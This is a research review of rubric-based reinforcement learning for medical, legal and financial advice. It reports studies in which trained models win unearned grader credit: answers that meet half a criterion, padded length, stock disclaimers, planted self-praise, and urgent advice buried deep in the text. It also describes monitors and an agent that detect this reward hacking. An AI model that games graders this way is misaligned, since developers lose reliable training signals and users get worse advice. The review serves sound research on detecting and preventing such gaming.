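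More detailed rubrics don't always produce a better model. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model with rubrics of four sizes. The largest, with 40 to 50 specific requirements, gave the best result on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, with 71.9 compared with 70.2 for the smallest. The smallest, with 5 to 8 requirements, gave the best results on all three exam benchmarks, including 84.0 compared with 79.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The second-smallest did worse than the smallest on five of the six benchmarks and tied on the other, so adding requirements did not steadily improve results. None of these benchmarks tests professional advice.

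Splitting criteria too finely can also make them easy to meet without giving better advice. A criterion for the warfarin question might require the answer to tell the man to seek urgent help if he notices unusual bleeding. If that criterion were split into three, the answer would only have to name a sign of bleeding, mention a doctor and describe something as urgent, and it could do all three without connecting them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) therefore recommends making each criterion the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

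Minor criteria can also dilute important ones. In the chest-pain example, calling an ambulance is worth 4 of 10 points. Adding ten one-point criteria on tone and layout would cut its share from 40 to 20 percent, unless the developer groups the new criteria and limits their combined weight.

Detail also doesn't necessarily settle disagreements among experts, as Borgohain and Mariathas's results on the wording of criteria suggest. Experts agreed closely when they used the detailed rubrics in *FrontierFinance* and in Lee and colleagues' study, but neither study had them use the coarse version for comparison.

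Some developers choose to use fewer score levels. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a grader with three possible verdicts per criterion, which the developers reduce to two because the middle one is noisy. An answer then gets no credit for partly meeting a requirement. Using two verdicts removes some unreliable distinctions but creates more ties between answers.

How detailed a rubric should be may depend on the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that small graders need more precise rubrics than large ones. A coarse final mark can also work well if the grader is given detailed instructions, as in Gunjal and colleagues' holistic scoring.

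### Finer scores from the same rubric

Developers can also make the reward finer without writing a longer rubric, for example by using the grader's probabilities, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If the grader gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 for one answer and 0.95 for another, a plain verdict treats both as a yes, but the probabilities distinguish them. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses such probabilities to combine several graders. However, a probability measures the grader's confidence, and a grader can be very confident that a mediocre answer meets a broad criterion.

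Another option is to look at which criteria an answer meets instead of only adding up points. In the chest-pain example, answers B and C both score 0.7, although they meet different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, separate such answers with a method from educational testing. They model the probability that an answer meets criterion $j$ as

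$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the answer's overall quality, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty (the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it), and $a_j$ measures how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits all the verdicts, given a starting assumption that most answers are close to average.

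Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, $a_j$ is 1 for each, and quality has a standard normal prior. An answer that meets the two easier criteria gets a reward of about 0.34. One that meets the two harder criteria but misses the easiest gets about 0.25, because missing something easy is strong evidence against an otherwise good answer. Additive scoring with equal weights would give both answers two thirds.

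On medical questions, this approach separated 83.3 percent of the pairs of answers that met the same number of criteria. Across four datasets, only one of them medical, the model trained this way met an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with additive scoring. Yazdani and colleagues came within 0.1 points of the additive result while judging only half the criteria, which would cut the cost of grading. They trained each version once.

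The method ignores the weights that experts assign, which is a serious drawback for professional advice. If the four chest-pain criteria were equally difficult and informative, answer B would beat answer C because it meets three criteria and C meets two, even though B tells a man with heart attack symptoms that he probably has indigestion.

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute much of their gain to a continuous reward that preserves partial credit and adds a bonus for long rubrics. This explanation is doubtful because additive scoring also gives partial credit. The bonus multiplies the rewards of all six answers to a question by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The gain may instead come from different weights or a different way of penalising errors.

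*RuACT* adds detail only where all answers get the same verdict. When every answer meets a criterion, a language model proposes narrower ones, and the method keeps up to three that some answers meet and others don't. Half of the original criterion's weight moves to the new ones, so the topic doesn't gain importance. With this change alone, Qwen3-4B scored 38.8 percent on HealthBench, compared with 37.6 percent for ordinary GRPO. The rewards also agreed slightly more often with a separate grader's judgments of quality (60.8 percent, up from 57.7). In a control that used shuffled versions of the narrower criteria, the rewards separated about as many answers, but agreement fell to 53.6 percent, below the level without splitting.

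## How do trained models win credit they have not earned?

A trained model wins unearned credit by writing answers that the training grader wrongly judges to meet a criterion. For example, the grader may give full credit for half of a two-part instruction, or accept a vague remark as a specific warning. With a weak grader, the reward can keep rising after the advice has stopped improving. A stronger grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An answer can also meet every criterion and still be worse advice, which is a fault of the rubric rather than the grader.

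### One grader trains, three others check

Mahmoud and colleagues separated real improvement from grader error by having different graders apply the same rubrics to the same answers. One grader supplied the training rewards. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the model's answers at regular intervals but never influenced training. Both scores used the same rubrics and formula, so any difference between them came from the graders' verdicts.

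To choose training graders, the team had several candidates grade an untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical questions and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority. The last two columns show errors as a share of all verdicts:

| Grader | Agreement with panel (%) | Wrongly credited (%) | Wrongly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
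| GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub, changing only the grader. The strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B and the weak one was GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is a realistic choice because Gunjal and colleagues used it to train their medical model. Qwen3-30B did far worse here, but it supplied the rewards in the main run of *InfiMed-ORBIT*, possibly in a different version.

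The panel can be wrong too. Measured against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, its unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.802 for the strong grader and 0.763 for the weak one. These scores are close, but the experts had judged answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from models trained against either grader, and the two graders differed much more once training began.

### The exploitation rate

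Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and asked how many of them the panel rejected. They call the result the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion. The sums run over every criterion of every test question.

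Take a single question, from the man on warfarin who has back pain, with an invented rubric and invented verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at step 100 | Credited at step 125 | Panel models that accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen | 5 | yes | yes | 3 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 4 | no | yes | 3 |
| States the maximum daily dose | 3 | no | yes | 0 |
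| Says which signs of bleeding need urgent care | 3 | no | yes | 1 |
| Tells him to inform the clinic that monitors his warfarin | 2 | no | no | 0 |

Three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 10. The only one that all three panel models reject is the maximum-dose criterion, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30 percent. If two rejections were enough, the bleeding criterion would also count, and the rate would be 60 percent. Requiring unanimous rejection therefore makes the published rates cautious estimates.

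The measure leaves out credit from earlier checks, so a rate of 30 percent doesn't mean that 30 percent of the model's whole score is unearned. A criterion counts as new again if the model loses credit for it and later regains it. The rate can also rise simply because genuine progress has slowed, which leaves fewer earned credits among the new ones.

### What happened with a weak and a strong grader

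The exploitation rate on medical questions rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong grader and showed no upward trend. On science questions, the rates were 63 to 75 percent with the weak grader and 19 to 28 percent with the strong one. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with larger trained models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

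The team also tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as grader. This test has its own rubrics and uses neither the training graders nor the panel.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader (%) | HealthBench score, strong grader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
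| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

For the first 200 steps, the weak grader was almost as useful as the strong one. After that, the model trained with it got slightly worse on HealthBench, while the scores GPT-4o mini gave it kept rising. By step 450, the model had lost 19 percent of its HealthBench gain according to the paper's published scores, though the paper reports the loss as a quarter. The model still finished well above its starting point on HealthBench.

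The team trained each version only once, so a fall of 1.5 points could be partly chance. The panel's scores make that less likely, because they show a similar pattern on different questions. The panel gave the model trained with the weak grader 0.25 at the start, 0.38 at step 250 and 0.36 at step 450.

### Three recurring errors

To find out what the graders were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 unearned credits from their four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' conflicting explanations and described the mistake in a sentence. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. Since language models did both steps, the percentages below are approximate. The example cases are invented.

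In 36.0 percent of cases, the grader gave full credit for part of a compound criterion. Suppose the rubric for the woman starting insulin asks for the signs of low blood sugar and what to do about them. An answer that lists shaking, sweating and confusion but never tells her to take sugar could still earn all the points. For a tenant facing eviction, a criterion might ask for the deadline for replying to the court and how to file the reply. An answer that gives only the deadline leaves the tenant unable to meet it. Most errors of this type involved a missing half, as in these examples, and a few involved lists that were too short.

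In 34.6 percent of cases, the grader treated something as stated when the answer had only implied it or left it out. Suppose a man asks whether to move his final-salary pension into an investment account. The rubric requires the answer to state that he would give up a guaranteed income for life, but the answer only calls the move "a major decision with lasting consequences". A grader trained on pension information can infer the loss of income from that phrase, but the man may not be able to.

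Nearly half of these errors concerned answers that made the main claim but left out a reason or qualification. Such omissions are serious in law. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, recommends giving credit for arguments and for legal requirements met, not for bare results. A grader that treats a correct conclusion as if it included the argument still gives credit for the bare result.

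In the remaining 29.4 percent, the grader accepted the right topic or a related concept in place of the right claim. Suppose a homeowner wants to sue a builder over a hidden defect, and under her local law the time limit runs from the day she discovered it. An answer that says the limit runs from the day the builder finished is on topic but wrong. If the grader credits it, training reinforces advice that could make her abandon a valid claim. In finance, a grader might accept a company's net margin where the criterion asks for its gross margin. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same kind of mistake with legal concepts in Lee and colleagues' Korean cases.

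GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics in general, not from the quirks of one model.

Stricter instructions may not help much, because the prompt in this study already told graders to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, is more lenient and allows an answer to meet a criterion implicitly, through context or tone. Developers who use that prompt are partly choosing to give credit for implied content.

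Newer graders make the same mistakes. In examples from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a criterion required a programmer to merge repetitive software tests. GPT-5.4 marked it as met because some of the tests had been merged, even though others had not. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error, rejecting an answer that described the right safeguard because the answer did not explicitly call it necessary.

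### Longer answers

If a brief mention can earn the points for a full explanation, a model gains by mentioning as many things as possible. Graders are also known to prefer long texts, which adds to the incentive. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained models to write research plans, and in early experiments the plans became much longer.

In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one. The model trained with the strong grader also improved, so longer answers alone don't prove that a model is gaming the grader. But the model trained with the weak grader added more text and improved less on HealthBench.

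Legal and financial answers also get longer during training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on PRBench questions with several different graders. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, between 35 and 96 percent of a model's answers hit the limit and were cut off. A client who received such an answer might miss a warning that would have come at the end. Answers grew longer with every grader, so the choice of grader can't fully explain the increase. Plesner and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the extra text was useful.

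### Does a more accurate grader train a better model?

The same study is the main challenge to the idea that developers should simply buy the most accurate grader. Plesner and colleagues trained models of three sizes on HealthBench with 12 graders. Three expensive models from different companies then judged the graders' verdicts and the trained models' answers. The table shows selected results on difficult HealthBench conversations. F1 measures how closely a grader agreed with the expensive models about which criteria an answer met.

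| Training grader | Grader's F1 | Score of trained Qwen3-8B | Score of trained Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the three expensive models equally often, but training with Gemma as the grader produced some of the best models, while training with Qwen ruined them. Gemma also matched or beat graders that agreed with the expensive models more often. It cost about 45 cents per 1,000 answers, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the expensive models. In law, scores rose from 0.30 before training to between 0.37 and 0.43 after training with each of seven graders.

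Very poor graders did damage. With LFM2 24B as the grader, the smallest model's average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps.

These results contradict Mahmoud and colleagues less than they seem to, because the training runs were short. The HealthBench runs stopped at about step 100 and the PRBench runs at about step 50. In the earlier study, the models trained with the weak and strong graders were only about 1 point apart at step 100 but almost 4 points apart at step 450, so a comparison that ends at step 100 could easily miss the damage. Plesner and colleagues say their results may not hold for longer training, and they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

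Agreement may also be a poor predictor because it treats all errors alike. If a grader rejects a correct statement, the model misses a reward and learns more slowly. If the grader accepts a bad one, the model is rewarded for the mistake and makes it more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how the average reward can then rise while real performance falls.

Studies with automatic checkers can test this more cleanly than rubric studies can, because a second, exact program can determine the right answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against a checker that erred towards acceptance produced a lower true reward than training on exact rewards in every repetition. It also matters which errors remain after a checker is repaired. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to models that differed by up to 38 points in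 true accuracy.

To exploit a grader's error, a model must first come across it during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments on such errors, describes a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python", which caused the model's accuracy to fall from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When the false reward came only half the time, the model did not exploit it. LLM graders may seldom have this protection, because their mistakes are fairly consistent.

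### A signal for when to stop

The exploitation rate requires verdicts from three expensive models at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. It compares how the trained model writes when it can read the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
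2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to these answers with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the average log-probability of the same answers again.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the answers.

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Suppose the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 61 and 45 percent. The gap is −0.3. If later training raises the value without the rubric to −0.6, the gap narrows to −0.1. The model has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it. Learning tricks for a particular grader gives no reason to expect this change.

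With the weak graders, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened, while with the strong graders it kept narrowing to the end. In all four main runs, the gap moved closely with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's reward did not show when the model had stopped improving, because it peaked at or near the last check in every run.

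The team checked two obvious ways the signal could mislead. The gap could narrow because answers written with the rubric got worse, but the panel's score for these answers in the medical run stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. It could also narrow because answers got longer, but the models trained with weak graders lengthened their answers most, and their gap stopped narrowing.

In the first check, before training, the model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Its score without the rubric never rose above 0.38 during training with the weak grader. So the model could already meet most of the rubric criteria, but it needed to learn when to do so.

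Stopping on time brought little benefit in these runs. In the weak-grader medical runs, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the peak of the training reward. The gap also doesn't show which criteria the grader gets wrong, and because it measures progress towards answers written for the rubric, it can't reveal a bad rubric.

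### Planting a bias in the grader

Ordinary graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by planting one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two graders. One scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and the other looks only for the planted feature. The reward is

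$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Suppose the planted bias is in favour of self-praise. A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.6 that ends by declaring itself thorough and accurate gets 1.1. A much better answer with a clean score of 0.9 and no such ending gets 0.9.

The team trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases: certain words, such as a "feel free to ask" closing; a warm, polite tone; a fixed three-part format; and self-praise. It tried each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of general instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations.

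Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first step at which the biased reward exceeds the clean reward by a set margin and a set share of the top-scoring answers contain the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of margin and share and took the most common result.

| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
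| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio helps explain the large differences in timing. It compares how often the feature appears in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers contain self-praise, for odds of 20 to 80, and 32 of 100 bad answers do, for odds of 32 to 68. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.47, or about 0.53. In that case, self-praise tends to come with low clean scores, which cancel part of the bonus. A polite closing is about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so low clean scores don't offset its bonus.

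Within each dataset, hacking began later when the odds ratio was lower. But there were only six runs, and the ratio ignores how common a feature is to begin with, which also matters. The model never exploited two of the biases, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it seldom produced those features there. This fits the finding in *Checking the Checkers* that a model can only exploit errors it comes across. The model also discovers a bias sooner when the bonus is bigger. For the planted words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

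Once a model starts exploiting a bias, the behavior can spread very quickly. The share of HealthBench answers with the planted words rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus. The format was probably hard for Qwen3-4B to produce, since it did so only 66 percent of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other three features.

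### What the planted biases cost

On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training on clean rewards raised this to 47.4. The score was only 44.4 with planted words and 43.2 with planted tone, so these biases removed most of the gain from training. With planted self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, which is 6.7 points below the untrained model's. A developer who stopped at step 400 would have seen no sign of that problem, because self-praise took hold only after step 460.

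Some of the damage might not have shown up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a test of everyday requests, the models trained with planted words and tone scored 10.5 and 10.7, close to the cleanly trained model's 10.6.

These harmful effects come from an artificial set-up. A fixed bonus of half the maximum clean score is a strong incentive, presumably stronger than an ordinary grader's preference for a friendly closing. The clean scores also come from a language model, although in a small check they differed by only 0.095 on average from scores given by two of the researchers.

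Models can learn to praise their own answers without anyone planting the praise. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a model on rewards from a rubric grader that compares answers in pairs, the most accurate grader of its kind in their tests. The trained model began claiming that its answers complied with the instructions, but it scored below the untrained model on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

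### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

CHERRL records when hacking began, so it can also be used to test methods for detecting hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing files, and gave it the logs of the six runs in which hacking occurred. The logs contained the training step, the question and its rubric, the answer and the overall reward, but they omitted the clean score and did not identify the bias the team had planted.

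The agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears at different steps, and narrows down when it became common. The best version came within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. In the sixth, which had the planted format, it was 82 steps late, but that habit grew so gradually that the reference could be anywhere from step 301 to 443. Each analysis cost about 5 cents.

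A simpler monitor was given three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps and judged each step separately. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, including all three on HealthBench, and giving it the rewards made no difference. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, so the pattern is visible only when nearly every answer ends that way and earlier ones did not.

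The agent was better at finding when the behaviour changed than at identifying why. It attributed the planted words on HealthBench to "length inflation", even though its evidence included the "feel free" phrase. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might shorten the answers and leave the real bias in place.

The agent also worked with complete logs after training had ended, when the habit was already obvious in the final answers. A developer would want the warning while the habit was still spreading. All six logs contained hacking, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model that had improved without hacking.

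## Why can an answer score higher on the rubric and be worse advice?

A better grader gives less unearned credit, but even if its every verdict is right, the rubric can still favor worse advice. Most rubrics reward answers for including things and take little away for errors or padding. Because points are added together, meeting several easy criteria can also make up for missing one that matters much more. Models trained on such rewards have learned to write long answers that cover more of the rubric but make the advice the person most needs hard to find.

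### The same graders with and without the rubric

The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong grader scored well on the rubric. The team had the reference panel of three graders compare this model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it did not.

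In the rubric-free comparison, each grader saw both answers, in both orders, and rated them from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Conciseness fell most, by 2.91 points, but the 0.85-point drop in factual correctness is more worrying in medicine. Each of the three graders rated the trained model lower overall.

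The instructions may have influenced this result. They required graders to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it isn't neutral.

Training with a strong grader instead of a weak one reduced the drop in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 points to 0.95.

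### Missing penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics had too few penalties. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight. About half of all the weight went to specific statements of fact, and the rest of the 90.2 percent went to lists, topics, style and safety disclaimers. Criteria against errors and other unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent.

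This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead. For the man on warfarin, a criterion can require a warning against ibuprofen. An answer that gives the warning might also invent a drug interaction, overstate a dose or spend three paragraphs on posture, and nobody would think to write a criterion for each.

Training changed the answers in line with the weights. Measured by weight, the share of criteria the model met for including something rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share it met for avoiding something fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A sentence telling the reader to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so adding one is an easy way to earn points.

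Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When an answer met more of the criteria for including something, it tended to make more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed no such link. The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims rather than from a higher error rate per claim.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where criteria against unwanted content carry 22.5 percent of the weight, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. They consider the smaller drop consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but that balance can't explain it, because the model wasn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free graders didn't see them. The kind of question is a likelier reason, since answers to HealthBench's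 questions grew to only about 3,400 characters.

Rubric rewards don't always lengthen answers. When Yang and colleagues used 29 reusable health criteria, the average answer shrank from 683 to 364 tokens. They caution that a model can take shortcuts in short answers too.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing penalties directly. In one of their training runs, an answer earned 1 point for each criterion it met and 0 for each it didn't, so leaving out a fact scored the same as getting it wrong. In another run, a wrong statement scored −1.

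Suppose one answer gets two required facts right and a third wrong, while another gets one right and leaves out the other two. With yes-or-no verdicts, the first answer scores two thirds and the second scores one third, but with the penalty both score one third.

The penalty raised the average across six medical benchmarks from 49.3 to 51.5 and the HealthBench Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4. Half of the gain in the average came from one exam, PubMedQA. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once.

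Li and colleagues' model did better without penalties, perhaps because their grader had to apply separate negative criteria. Zhu and colleagues' grader only had to detect that a required statement was wrong.

### Answers that bury the key advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal and attributes it to how additive scoring combines the verdicts. The team trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with additive scoring, then scored its HealthBench answers in two ways. Coverage, the figure most studies report, is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. The second score uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the team held out from training. These check, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

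Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the held-out physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physician score fell in all three training runs, and it also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. Two graders that were not given a rubric also preferred the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, one in 66 percent of the pairs with a clear winner and the other in 94 percent.

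One test message reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The first of two physician criteria requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or hiding the referral in a long text. The second requires it either to ask for the details that determine whether this is an emergency or to explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters (roughly 1,800 words) and failed both.

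In another case, the first instruction to call 911 came 2,165 characters into the answer, probably several screens down on a phone. If a criterion requires only that the answer mention calling 911, the grader would be right to mark it as met, but a frightened person might stop reading before reaching the instruction. Likewise, a tenant with a court deadline tomorrow might not read far enough to see it mentioned if it comes after ten paragraphs on tenants' rights.

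The score on the physician criteria fell long before the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues saw with their weak grader. In a repeat of the training on a smaller test set, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so stopping at step 50 would have been too late to prevent most of the loss.

### How easy criteria make up for a hard one

Under additive scoring, a criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can add as many points as the right decision about going to hospital, but the reminder takes no clinical judgement. A model that often gets the decision wrong can raise its reward more easily by adding reminders than by improving its decisions.

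To test this explanation, the team kept the wording of the criteria and changed other parts of the training. The physician-criteria and coverage columns below both come from the same LLM grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Training | Physician criteria | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
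| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, weak KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, holistic scoring | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

The new weights didn't help, although they tripled the value of critical criteria, removed all credit for formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. Weights also control the total less than they seem to when a grader scores each criterion on a scale instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, of two equally weighted criteria, the one with the larger gap between the grader's scores for good and bad answers then affects the total more.

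The KL penalty lowers the model's reward as its behaviour departs from the original. At the strong setting, it restored most of the score on the physician criteria, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. The grader received the original criteria in a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Holistic scoring, which had also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, recovered slightly more.

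Length may be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it. The team rules it out because answers 42 percent shorter did no better, but those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The training that kept answers close to their original length also kept most of the score. However, holistic scoring produced much longer answers than the lower limit did, and those answers still scored almost 10 points higher.

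Another comparison suggests that the rubrics aren't harmful in themselves. When the team trained the model to imitate existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, it reached 66.3 on the physician criteria, well above the untrained model. Choosing the best-scoring of six ordinary answers seems fairly safe, but problems arise when a model can keep changing its answers to gain points.

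The effect also depends on the subject. On a common set of four general criteria, additive training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The study didn't cover law or finance. Advice on an urgent legal problem is probably more like medical advice than like creative writing, but nobody has tested whether additive training lowers scores there too.

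### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

The team's own remedy, ProRubric, rewrites a checklist as two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 separate criteria, with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | The group fails if, for example, the answer |
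|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations or a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaves out CT scans of both painful areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

Each group ends with a failure clause, which describes a fault that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The last column gives examples. In an ordinary rubric, a model can make up for a penalty by meeting more criteria, but here meeting more criteria in the same group doesn't restore the credit.

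If $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. In practice, the grader reads the group's description and returns a single verdict, rather than separate scores for a program to multiply.

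For example, suppose one group for the man with chest pain has three equally weighted criteria. The model has a 0.9 probability of explaining that he may be having a heart attack, a 0.9 probability of telling him not to drive, and only a 0.2 probability of telling him to call an ambulance. If these are independent, the probability that the model meets all three criteria and earns the group's weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162.

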